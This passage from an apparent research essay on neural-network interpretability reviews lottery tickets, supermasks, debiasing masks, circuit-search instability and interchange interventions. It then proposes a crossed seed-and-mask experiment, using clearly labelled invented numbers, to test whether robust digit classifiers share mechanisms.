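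High overlap between masks wouldn't establish a shared mechanism either. Paganini and Forde took masks found on one dataset, retrained the masked networks on other datasets, and found that they generally remained competitive. If the same mask can support both a digit classifier and a clothing classifier, two digit classifiers could have identical masks even if one relies on shape and the other on colour.

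### Lottery tickets in feature space

A better comparison would look at what the surviving weights compute. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, do this in small networks that learn a logical formula. The formula has several clauses of four inputs each, and it is true if all four inputs of any clause are on. A matrix C₀ mixes the inputs before they reach the layer of interest, W₁, so a single weight has no obvious meaning. But the product

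C₁ = W₁C₀

gives the strength with which each neuron responds to each original input. In a trained network, C₁ contains recognisable codes, meaning patterns of signs over the four inputs of a clause. Four plus signs, for example, make a neuron respond when the whole clause is on.

Removing a weight can create a code even when training has not changed either of a neuron's weights. Suppose the weights are 0.5 and −0.6, and C₀ gives the neuron's responses to two original inputs by adding the weights for one and subtracting the second weight from the first for the other. The responses are −0.1 and 1.1. If the mask deletes the −0.6, both responses become 0.5, so the neuron has two plus signs instead of one.

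Bebchuk and Shavit give an example in which the mask kept 25% of the weights. The fully trained network was 97.8% accurate, and masking it without retraining lowered this to 72.5%. The same mask on the initial weights gave 85.6% before retraining and 96.3% after. Without retraining, the trained weights did worse under the mask than the initial ones, so in this run the mask wasn't simply exposing a finished mechanism in the trained network.

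Retraining often rebuilt a code in a different neuron. In one case, a neuron would have had to carry codes for four clauses, and training moved one of them to a less crowded neuron. Across runs, retrained networks recovered the same clause and sign pattern somewhere in the network more often than in the original neuron. Comparing families of codes would therefore show much the same mechanism, even though comparing neurons one by one would show a different one.

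This supports the version of the shared-core hypothesis in which different components run the same algorithm, though part of the result follows from accuracy alone. A network that computes the formula correctly has to detect each clause somewhere, and four plus signs are the natural way to detect one, so any accurate network would recover many of the same families.

The comparison with random masks is more informative. The table covers networks of 32 neurons with half of their first-layer weights removed. The ticket mask keeps the weights with the largest estimated effect on a trained network's error, then rewinds them to their initial values.

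| | Random mask | Ticket mask |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after training | 73.6% | 76.7% |
| Full network's codes recovered in the same neuron | 20.0% | 52.8% |
| Locations of those codes with at most one wrong sign before retraining | 45.6% | 66.6% |

The full network's accuracy was 77.1%. Before retraining, about 37% of all locations were within one sign of a suitable code under either mask, but the ticket mask put more of these near-codes where the trained network had its codes. It seems to have preserved about half of the original arrangement, with retraining supplying the rest. The random mask led to a mostly different arrangement that was only three points less accurate.

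A study of the digits can't copy this method directly, because the method requires knowing the formula and all its possible codes in advance. Bebchuk and Shavit don't claim that their account extends to larger networks.

### Supermasks

A mask can also turn an untrained network into a working classifier. Zhou and colleagues call such masks supermasks. An untrained network classifies MNIST digits with about 10% accuracy, which is chance. When they trained a copy, built a mask from its largest final weights and applied it to the initial weights, accuracy rose to nearly 40%. Preferring large weights that had also kept their sign during training raised it to about 80%. Replacing each surviving weight with a constant of the same sign gave up to 86% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10.

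Those masks came from trained networks, so they could have carried the solution over from training. Zhou and colleagues then left the weights at their random initial values and trained only the mask, using gradient descent on the probability of keeping each weight. The masked networks reached 95.3% accuracy on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10. Their best MNIST result, 98.0%, also used weights of constant magnitude, rescaled to compensate for the missing ones. Ordinary training of the same architecture reached 97.7%.

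Pruning can turn random weights into a feature detector without training them. Suppose a unit has a random weight for every pixel, and the task is to detect vertical strokes. The experimenter keeps the positive weights on pixels inside the stroke and the negative weights on pixels outside it, and deletes the rest. About half of the weights remain, and together they respond to a vertical stroke, although they still have their original random values. A network with 266,000 weights, like the one in the MNIST experiment, has 2^266,000 possible masks.

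When a learned mask turns a trained network into a shape classifier, the mask's success alone can't establish that the trained network already had a mechanism for shape. The stroke detector's weights were present before masking, but the unmasked network didn't use the detector, and finding it required thousands of labelled digits. If having the weights were enough to count as having the mechanism, a large random network would have a classifier for almost anything, including colour.

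### Masks that remove a shortcut

Several groups have trained masks to make biased networks robust. Zhang and colleagues (2021) froze a trained network, learned which weights to keep, and reported subnetworks that relied less on misleading cues. *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) points out that this approach needs enough training images in which those cues do not predict the correct label.

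Their argument uses a simplified task with two labels, one reliable feature and several misleading cues, each of which agrees with the label with probability p. Let π₀ be the probability that the mask keeps the reliable feature's weight, and πᵢ the probability that it keeps the weight of cue i, whose size relative to the reliable feature's weight is αᵢ. An upper bound on the training error falls as this quantity grows:

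π₀ + (2p − 1) Σ αᵢπᵢ

If p = 0.995, the factor 2p − 1 is 0.99, and the mask has almost as much reason to keep a misleading weight as a reliable one of the same size. On a test where the cues are random, p is 0.5 and the second term vanishes, so those weights no longer help. Showing the exceptions more often until the cues agree with the label half the time removes the second term from training as well. (The argument concerns a bound, so it explains the direction of the problem better than its size.)

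Park and colleagues propose a four-stage method. They first train a helper network that relies heavily on the shortcut, and treat the images it gets wrong as probable exceptions to it. They then train the main network normally and freeze it. Next, they learn a mask while showing the exceptions more often and making the network's internal activity more similar for images with the same label. Finally, they fine-tune the remaining weights towards the same goals.

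When only 0.5% of the coloured digits in training were exceptions, this method reached 93.41% accuracy on images with balanced colours, compared with 86.74% for the next best method and 62.36% for ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues' method scored 60.98%, slightly below ordinary training, as expected from the argument about rare exceptions.

The 93.41% is the result of the whole procedure, including the fine-tuning. Another experiment, with 1% exceptions, helps to separate the effects of the parts. It used a different optimiser, which lowered all the scores.

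| Fine-tuning | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.10% | 50.29% |
| Exceptions shown more often | 73.20% | 84.79% |
| The same, with activity pulled together | 79.28% | 87.96% |

The mask added 7 to 12 points in each row. Showing the exceptions more often added 30 points without a mask, so most of the gain in robustness came from changing the weights.

*Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) provides a clearer test because it also measured the masked network before fine-tuning. Its method, PruSC, groups images by the network's internal activity rather than looking for misclassified images. Assuming that images with the same misleading cue lie close together, it learns a mask that breaks up those groups. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where gender is a shortcut because blond men make up only 1% of the training images.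 The scores below are for whichever combination of gender and hair colour the network classified worst.

| Network | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 48.5% |
| Masked, no fine-tuning | 43.7% |
| Masked, then fine-tuned | 89.6% |
| Fine-tuned without a mask | 78.9% |
| Last layer retrained, no mask | 79.5% |

Le and colleagues conclude that the trained network contains a subnetwork that uses only reliable features. The 43.7% result doesn't support this, because the masked network was no more robust than the original until fine-tuning changed its weights. The mask seems to have redirected the fine-tuning, which ended almost 11 points higher with the mask than without it.

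The last row gives better evidence that the original network already had something useful. Retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 31 points without changing any of the earlier processing, so the earlier layers must have held information about hair colour that the original last layer underused. Consistent with this, Park and colleagues found that resetting the surviving weights to their initial values after masking limited the improvement, so the trained values were worth keeping.

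The strongest case for a mask that reveals a mechanism is still the digit experiment of De Moura Matos and co-authors, in which a mask made a trained network more robust without changing its weights. Supermasks make this evidence less conclusive, since the mask could have built part of the solution. But it could only keep or remove whole filters and units. In the small digit network, a mask of this kind has 570 entries instead of about 432,000, which leaves far less room for building a classifier by selection. Learning the same kind of mask, from the same images, on an untrained network would settle much of the doubt. The result would be due to selection if the untrained network became nearly as accurate, and to the trained filters if it stayed near chance.

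### What happens to features when a trained model loses weights

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, pruned three language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters once, without retraining them. They trained a sparse autoencoder, the kind of feature dictionary that McCann used, on each model before and after pruning. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the other dictionary were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

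The pruning method greatly affected how many features survived. When 30% of Gemma 2's weights were removed, 21% of features survived if the method removed the smallest weights first, and 79% survived if its ranking also took account of how active each weight's input was. Rare features survived better than common ones. In Gemma 3, removing the smallest 30% of weights left 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features and 14.6% of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features are more vulnerable because they depend on weights that many features share.

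The dictionaries may explain some of this. Two autoencoders trained from different seeds on the same model matched on only 1.1% to 3.9% of their features. The much higher survival rates seem to come from comparing autoencoders with the same seed, so shared starting values may have inflated them, as in McCann's comparison. A feature that rarely fires receives few updates in training and could stay close to its starting values in both dictionaries. It would then appear to survive regardless of what pruning did to the model.

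Borobia and colleagues also removed features one at a time and measured the change in the model's predictions. Surviving features mattered no more than lost ones, with differences of at most 1.2%. They take this as evidence that survival doesn't predict causal importance. But the test replaces the model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which in Gemma 3 missed 37% of the variance. That error is present whichever feature they remove, and it probably accounts for most of the measured change, so it could easily have hidden a real difference between the two groups.

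Some of the pruned models had also become much worse at predicting text, so they weren't behaviourally equivalent to the originals. For these reasons, the study provides little evidence about whether pruned digit classifiers would keep their mechanisms. It does show that a feature dictionary must itself be tested across seeds before anyone uses it to compare networks.

### Does the reduced network respond to interventions like the original?

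*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (CMR) tests more directly whether pruning preserves a mechanism. It replaces a unit with a constant, usually its average activity, instead of setting it to zero. If a unit averages 2 and feeds the next unit through a weight of 0.3, the experimenter deletes it and adds 0.6 to the next unit's bias. (The method can also replace a unit with a weighted sum of the units that remain.) In the simplest case, the expected damage to the output scores is

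Var(a) × ‖w‖²

where a is the unit's activity and w is its list of outgoing weights. Units with the lowest scores go first. A unit that hardly varies, or hardly affects anything, is cheap to replace.

The experimenter then performs the same interchange interventions on the original and reduced networks, using only units present in both, and records how often the labels agree. Because the units keep their identities, the comparison doesn't need a flexible alignment map, which could produce a match by itself.

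*Causal Mechanism Reduction* also derives a guarantee. Suppose that after every interchange, the original network's top score leads the next by at least γ, and let D be the average squared change in the output scores, summed over the labels. A label can change only if some score shifts by at least γ/2, so

agreement ≥ 1 − 4D / γ²

With γ = 4 and D = 0.2, the two networks must agree on at least 95% of interchanges. The guarantee is weaker for images near the boundary between two labels, where γ is small. These ambiguous digits are also where a difference in mechanism would be most likely to show.

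In a small vision transformer, accuracy after fine-tuning did not distinguish careful pruning from random pruning. Every method, including random removal of units, ended within 0.7 points of the original accuracy of 84.62%. In the interchange tests, which used convolutional networks, choosing units by CMR's score kept the output probabilities consistently closer to the original network's, but improved label matching only slightly.

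For a pruned digit classifier, an experimenter could apply interchange interventions to the same filters at three points: in the original network, straight after masking, and after retraining. If swapping the filters' activity between a red 3 and a green 7 shifts the output scores towards 7 at all three points, the mask probably revealed a mechanism that was already there. If the swap works only after retraining, the mask redirected training. If it works straight after masking but has no effect in the original network, masking itself created the mechanism. The experimenter should compare scores as well as labels, because a strong colour signal in the original network could keep the label the same even when shape affects the scores.

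## An experiment that could tell the hypotheses apart

Before comparing the circuits of two networks, an experimenter has to know how much the search method's results vary on a single network. Suppose the experimenter searches two robust digit classifiers for the circuits behind their answers and finds different sets of filters. The networks may have different mechanisms, but the difference could also come from the search, because a second search of the first network might have found a different set too.

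### Many circuits in one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They tested every possible circuit by running it without the rest of the network. They found 85 circuits that made no errors, and could interpret each one as a combination of logic gates in 536 different ways on average.

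They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and using interchange interventions to look for parts of the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

Méloux and colleagues found the same problem with handwritten digits. They trained a network to tell 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits, even though they searched only its last few layers, which were three units wide.

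These counts exaggerate the number of different mechanisms. Two circuits count as different if they differ by a single connection, and a connection that does nothing can be included or left out. Twelve such connections would produce 2¹², or 4,096, valid circuits that all share one mechanism. Méloux and colleagues also treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, whereas the convergence hypothesis allows a mechanism to be in different filters. The two algorithms that both matched the XOR network are harder to dismiss, because the usual causal test couldn't distinguish them.

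The control is to find several valid circuits in each digit classifier and use the overlap among them as the baseline for comparing circuits from different networks.

Pruned networks will probably still need this control. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that small networks with wider hidden layers had significantly more equivalent circuits, but that training methods favouring sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness.

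### Repeating the search

The search can also give different results because it uses a limited sample of data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) ran circuit searches on three language models, each time with a new sample of prompts drawn with replacement. Each sample therefore repeated some prompts and left out about 37%. Circuits from the same model had an average overlap of 0.561.

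Two identical networks would also score about 0.561 under this search, so an experimenter who found an overlap of 0.5 between two seeds might report different mechanisms even though nearly all of the disagreement came from sampling.

The circuit found also depended on the search settings. In one model, changing how the search combined evidence and what it substituted for the removed activity produced a circuit whose overlap with the most typical one was only 0.086.

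Some of this instability is less worrying than it looks. In the same model, the circuits for the name-completion task had only 3 to 12 connections, so small differences change the overlap a lot. For example, two six-connection circuits that share four connections have an overlap of 4/8, or 0.5, so two borderline connections in each can halve the score. The name-completion circuits also disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Since they don't reproduce the model's behaviour, low overlap between them is weak evidence about its mechanism.

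More data would reduce sampling error but wouldn't help if several circuits are equally valid. Méloux and colleagues distinguish these two causes but don't claim to have separated them. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. For nine digit classifiers, that would mean at least 900 searches, which is manageable for networks this small.

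In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) choose a circuit by repeating the search on random subsets of the images. In their main vision experiments, they run it 1,000 times, deleting each image with probability 0.6 before each run. They include a component if the results establish that more than 95% of such runs would include it, and exclude it if the results establish that more than 95% would leave it out. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the component out of the final circuit.

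They prove that these decisions wouldn't change if someone added, removed or replaced up to r images, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Here τ is the voting threshold and p is the probability of deleting an image. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the ratio is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one image. To cover changes to five images at the same threshold, each run would have to delete about 89% of the images.

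Anani and colleagues report that their circuits also agree across random seeds, but those seeds vary the search procedure while the trained network stays the same. Even perfect agreement would show only that the search is repeatable. An experimenter has to report this agreement separately from agreement between networks trained with different seeds.

A core for recognising digits also has to pass its tests on all ten digits, because a circuit tested only on one class can score 100% by giving the same answer every time. In a ResNet-101, Anani and colleagues' circuits kept 34% of the channels and scored 95% on ImageNet, compared with 78% for the whole network. The circuits could outscore the network because each was for one class, such as crocodiles, and was tested only on images of that class.

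### Activity that no image produces

After an interchange intervention on 12 of the 50 filters, the layer may hold a pattern that no image would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric reason to expect this. Suppose the natural activity of two units fills a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first unit's value from the point (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

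If later layers ignore the shift, it doesn't undermine claims about the network's answers. But the shift can activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs never use. Grant and colleagues construct a small example with two classes, A and B, and three ReLU units, the third of which is inactive on every natural input. They shift the activity for a class-B input by the average difference between the classes. The answer changes to A as intended, but in one of the two cases it does so only because the third unit became active. In that case, an experimenter who looked only at the answer would wrongly conclude that the intervention had worked through the network's normal mechanism.

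As a control, the experimenter should measure how far the swapped activity lies from natural activity. Grant and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another, and compare it with the distance between natural samples. In the digit experiment, the experimenter should also list the units that stay inactive on all ordinary images and recalculate the success rate without the swaps that activate them.

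This matters even more for transfer between networks, since an imperfect alignment map adds its own distortion. In an artificial task, Grant and colleagues fitted alignments on one group of classes and tested them on another. Alignments that caused less distortion worked better on the new classes, and distortion accounted for 73% of the variation in success. A failed transfer between two digit classifiers could therefore result from distorted activity rather than different mechanisms.

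### Parts that serve every task

A circuit can recur reliably without being specific to the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models, using attention heads and MLP blocks (which process each position of the text separately) as components. For a typical model and task, 89% of the components in one example's circuit also appeared in the circuits of at least half the other examples.

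Yet removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second search method, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits that the first method found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, largely because they contained the same MLP blocks. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23, so the choice of method could change a circuit more than the choice of task did.

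Single neurons showed the reverse pattern. Removing a task's own neurons did far more damage than removing another task's, but only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit recurred in at least half the examples. The result of a specificity test can depend on the size of the parts removed, so an experimenter should run it on both whole filters and directions in a layer's activity.

For the digits, a second output layer could serve as the second task. The experimenter freezes the network, attaches a new layer to its 500 units and trains that layer to name the ink colour. Removing the shape core should damage digit recognition much more than colour naming. The usual swap provides an even better test. If a red 3 receives the core activity of a green 7, the network should answer "7" and the new layer should still answer "red". If it answers "green", the supposed core carries the image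 as a whole. (A network that discards colour early would need another property, such as stroke thickness.)

The random sets used to control for size should also match the circuit in the number and type of components and come from outside it, as in Li and Subramani.

### Networks with known answers

The experimenter also needs to test the whole procedure on networks whose relation is already known. A pair with identical mechanisms is easy to make by copying a digit classifier, then renumbering the copy's filters and rescaling its ReLU units without changing its outputs. Activity should transfer between the original and the copy almost perfectly. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* used rescaled copies like this to expose a faulty pruning criterion, and they could also expose a faulty alignment map.

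It is harder to build networks that give the same answers through different mechanisms, and Schiffman's comparison of transformers did not include such networks as a control. Sun and Toneva describe a way to build them. They obtain several explicit programs for a task and check that the programs really differ. They then train networks to agree with a chosen program under interchange interventions, so that each network has to reproduce the program's intermediate steps as well as its answers.

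A version of the experiment with digits could train two groups of networks, each to follow a different program. One program would count closed loops and note their positions before choosing a digit, and the other would compare the whole outline with ten templates. Software can calculate both programs' intermediate values from the image. Both groups would have to reach the same accuracy on images with reshuffled colours. Activity should then transfer well between networks in the same group and badly between networks in different groups. If it transfers well between groups too, a high transfer score for two ordinary seeds would not show that they share a mechanism.

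These deliberately built mechanisms may differ more than any two that ordinary training produces. The method must at least pass this test, but even if it does, it could still miss a subtler difference.

### Why the masks have to come first

No published study appears to have crossed training seeds with pruning masks in equally robust image classifiers and then transferred activity between them. He and colleagues come closest by comparing circuit size across seeds, but they measured each network separately and didn't transfer activity from one to another.

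A crossed design trains a network for every combination of seed and mask. It can't use masks that come from pruning the networks, because each of those is tailored to the seed that produced it. Suppose filter 12 detects the top bar of a 7 under seed 1, and pruning keeps the weights it needs. Under seed 2, filter 12 starts with unrelated weights, and the same mask keeps an arbitrary selection of them. In a grid of three seeds and the three masks derived from them, three networks would have a tailored mask and six an arbitrary one. The experimenter couldn't separate the effect of the mask from the effect of the mismatch between mask and seed.

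To keep the masks independent of the training seeds, researchers can draw them at random before any training, with the same density in each layer, and apply every mask to every seed.

A density of 0.5 is a better choice for the main experiment than 0.1. At 0.1, two networks with the same seed but different masks would share only a tenth of their starting weights. Having the same seed would then mean very little, and the design would almost guarantee a finding that seeds make no difference.

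Random masks can only redirect training, so this design doesn't test the effects of pruning a trained network. The experimenter could test those with a second set of networks, using pruning to find several masks for each seed. The comparisons would have to be between masks within a seed, because "mask 1" would not be the same mask in different seeds.

### Matching the networks' behaviour

High accuracy on ordinary test images is a poor guide to how networks respond to edited images. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) used images of three coloured digits in which the ink's hue tracked digit size. Ordinary convolutional networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited one digit, the networks disagreed with the shape-based label 26% of the time, the same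 rate at which hue-based labels disagreed with it.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also suggest how to choose informative edits. Their method starts with a list of candidate explanations of a network, makes an edit for which the candidates predict different responses, and discards those whose predictions were wrong. It repeats this until no permitted edit can separate the remaining candidates, which took 13.6 edits per image on average. The method's guarantee holds only if the list contains the right explanation. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the resulting certificates could be wrong, and 20 random interventions exposed 69% of the faulty ones.

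To test whether behaviour matches, the experimenter should search for images on which the nine networks disagree, by recolouring, shifting, slanting and breaking the digits, and should also keep a random test set to bound the overall rate of disagreement. If two networks agree on all of n random images, their disagreement rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so agreement on 300 images is enough to support a tolerance of 1%. But the targeted search is more likely to find a rare kind of image on which the networks always disagree.

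The experimenter must exclude networks that fail the robustness match before examining their mechanisms. In a crossed design, replacing one network means replacing its seed or its mask in every network that uses it. The experimenter should also report how many networks were excluded, because a strict filter could select networks that happen to have similar mechanisms.

### From one network's core to another's

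With the nine networks matched, the experiment has six steps.

1. Record the thresholds for necessity, sufficiency and successful transfer before testing.
2. Search each network for its core 100 times on resampled images, and keep the parts that recur.
3. Test each core for sufficiency and necessity on new images of all ten digits, against random sets of the same size.
4. Fit an alignment map between each pair of networks, with only rescaling and rotation allowed.
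5. Transfer core activity in both directions, and check for distortion.
6. Repeat the transfer with the components outside the core.

Recording claims in advance is practical. He and colleagues registered 223 claims about circuits in language models, each with a predicted range for the number of interventions needed to test it. They confirmed 220 of the claims, and the number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89%. Their results also show why to avoid claiming that no smaller set of heads is enough. Testing that claim requires ruling out every smaller set, while showing that two heads are enough takes only one successful pair. Ruling out all pairs of heads took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. The digit network's 50 filters can form about 121 billion sets of 12, so an experimenter can establish that a core works but can't check every alternative of the same size.

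In the search itself, the removed filters should take their activity from an altered image, as in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*.

For the transfer, let h_A be network A's activity on the donor image and h_B network B's activity on the base, both measured from their averages. P_A and P_B pick out the two cores, and R is the alignment map from one to the other. The activity inserted into B is

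h_new = h_B − P_B h_B + R P_A h_A

The first two terms remove B's own core activity, and the last puts A's in its place. The cores need the same number of dimensions, and that number should be large enough for all nine networks to pass the sufficiency test.

The experimenter fits R to the two networks' ordinary activity on the same images, without using the results of any swaps, which gives R less opportunity to learn the task itself. Fitting R on seven digits and testing it on the other three reduces this risk further. So does running the transfer in the convolutional layer as well as the 500-unit layer, because in the 500-unit layer the transfer could succeed easily by matching digit averages.

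### The transfer score

A raw success rate is hard to interpret, because some swaps work by luck and some fail even within a single network. The transfer score corrects for both:

score = (transfer − random baseline) / (self-transfer − random baseline)

Transfer is the share of swaps after which network B gives the donor's digit. Self-transfer is the same share when the activity comes from B itself. The experimenter sets the random baseline by repeating the procedure once with random subspaces of the same size and once with an untrained network as the donor, then taking the higher result. A score of 0 means the other network's core works no better than the baseline, and a score of 1 means it works as well as B's own.

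*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses a measure of the same form for experiments that restore a damaged run of one network, and limits each value to the range from 0 to 1. Transfer between networks is better measured without those limits, because they would hide negative values, which mean that the inserted activity did worse than the baseline.

Asiaee also points out that changing the sampling rule for interventions changes the claim. If donors were random digits, one swap in ten would use the same digit as the base and would succeed without moving any shape information. The donor should always be a different digit from the base, in a colour that neither digit had in training.

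The number of swaps depends on the precision required. To estimate one success rate to within ε with probability 1 − δ, a standard bound that Asiaee uses requires

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

Estimating one transfer to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 4,612 swaps. Nine networks form 36 pairs, or 72 transfers counting both directions. For all 72 estimates to fall within that margin with 95% confidence, each transfer needs 9,957 swaps. These figures assume that the experimenter chooses the number of swaps in advance. An experimenter who checks the results along the way and stops when they look good needs intervals that allow for repeated checking, which Asiaee's method provides.

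### A worked example with invented numbers

All the results in this example are invented. Combining each of three seeds with each of three masks gives nine networks. Of the 36 pairs of networks, nine share a seed, nine share a mask, and 18 share neither.

Suppose the random baseline is 0.12 and self-transfer is 0.92 throughout, so the denominator of the score is 0.80.

| Invented result | Transfer | Score |
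|---|---|---|
| Core activity works in the other network | 0.90 | 0.975 |
| Core activity mostly fails in the other network | 0.30 | 0.225 |
| Mixed result, shape subspace | 0.86 | 0.925 |
| Mixed result, other components | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The first result would favour convergence if it held for all 36 pairs and the components outside the core either transferred too or had no effect of their own. The second result would favour contingency if the renumbered copies had scored close to 1.

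The shared-core hypothesis predicts the mixed result, but testing the components outside the core requires different images. On clear digits, swapping these components should hardly change the answer even within one network, so the denominator would be close to zero. The test therefore needs badly written digits on which these components determine the answer, such as figures halfway between a 4 and a 9. A swap then succeeds if it changes the answer to the donor's, from 4 to 9 or from 9 to 4. The 0.92 in the example assumes that such digits exist. If they don't, the components outside the core have no effect that could differ between networks.

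A score is unreliable when its denominator, the gap between self-transfer and the baseline, is small. With a denominator of 0.80, an error of 0.02 in the transfer rate changes the score by 0.025. If a flexible alignment map raised the baseline to 0.80, the denominator would be 0.12 and the same error would change the score by 0.17. The experimenter could require a gap of at least 0.5 before calculating a score.

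The three groups of pairs need separate averages. Suppose pairs that share a seed score 0.975 and all the others score 0.225. The average over all 36 pairs would be 0.41, which looks like moderate similarity everywhere, but the group averages would suggest that sharing a seed causes the similarity.

### Thirty-six pairs but nine networks

The 36 scores aren't independent, because every network appears in eight of them, so one unusual network could produce eight low scores. If those eight were 0.225 and the other 28 were 0.975, the average would be 0.81. An experimenter who treated the pairs as 36 separate observations might report that the networks generally diverge, even though eight of the nine were interchangeable.

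Running more swaps makes each score more precise for these nine networks but adds no information about a tenth.

A permutation test can account for the structure of the data. The experimenter shuffles the seed labels among the three networks with the same mask, then recalculates the average for pairs that share a seed. If seeds make no difference, shuffling should not systematically change that average. Three seeds and three masks allow (3!)², or 36, distinct ways to group the networks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/36, or 0.028, even if the seed explains everything. Six seeds with the same three masks would allow (6!)², or 518,400, groupings from 18 networks. Three seeds are enough to illustrate the calculation and find faults in the method, but a real test should have at least six.

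### What each outcome would mean

| Outcome | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Core activity transfers in all three groups of pairs, and the other components also transfer or have no effect of their own | Convergence | Everything that affects the answer is interchangeable |
| Core activity transfers in all three groups, but the other components affect badly written digits and don't transfer | Shared core | The core recurs while other effective parts depend on the run |
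| Core activity fails to transfer in all three groups, although self-transfer works | Contingency | Each combination of seed and mask has its own mechanism |
| Core activity transfers only between networks with the same seed | Contingency | The initial weights or the image order decide the mechanism |
| Core activity transfers only between networks with the same mask | Contingency | The mask sends training towards a particular mechanism |
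| Core activity transfers within a few clusters that match neither seeds nor masks | Contingency, with a few recurring mechanisms | More seeds could show whether the clusters belong to one family of algorithms |
| One network fails with the other eight | None yet | It could be a rare mechanism or a failed search |
| Cores overlap little, but repeated searches of one network overlap just as little | None | The search accounts for the difference |
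| Core activity also transfers into colour classifiers | None | The supposed core is probably a general encoding of the image |
| Transfer works between networks trained to follow different programs | None | A high score can't rule out different mechanisms |
| Transfer fails between a network and its renumbered, rescaled copy | None | The search or the alignment map is at fault |
| Self-transfer is close to the random baseline | None | The experimenter hasn't found a core |
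| Transfer succeeds only when it activates units that are silent on all ordinary images | None | The inserted activity may work through a path that the network doesn't normally use |
| The networks disagree on new shifted images | None | They weren't behaviourally equivalent |
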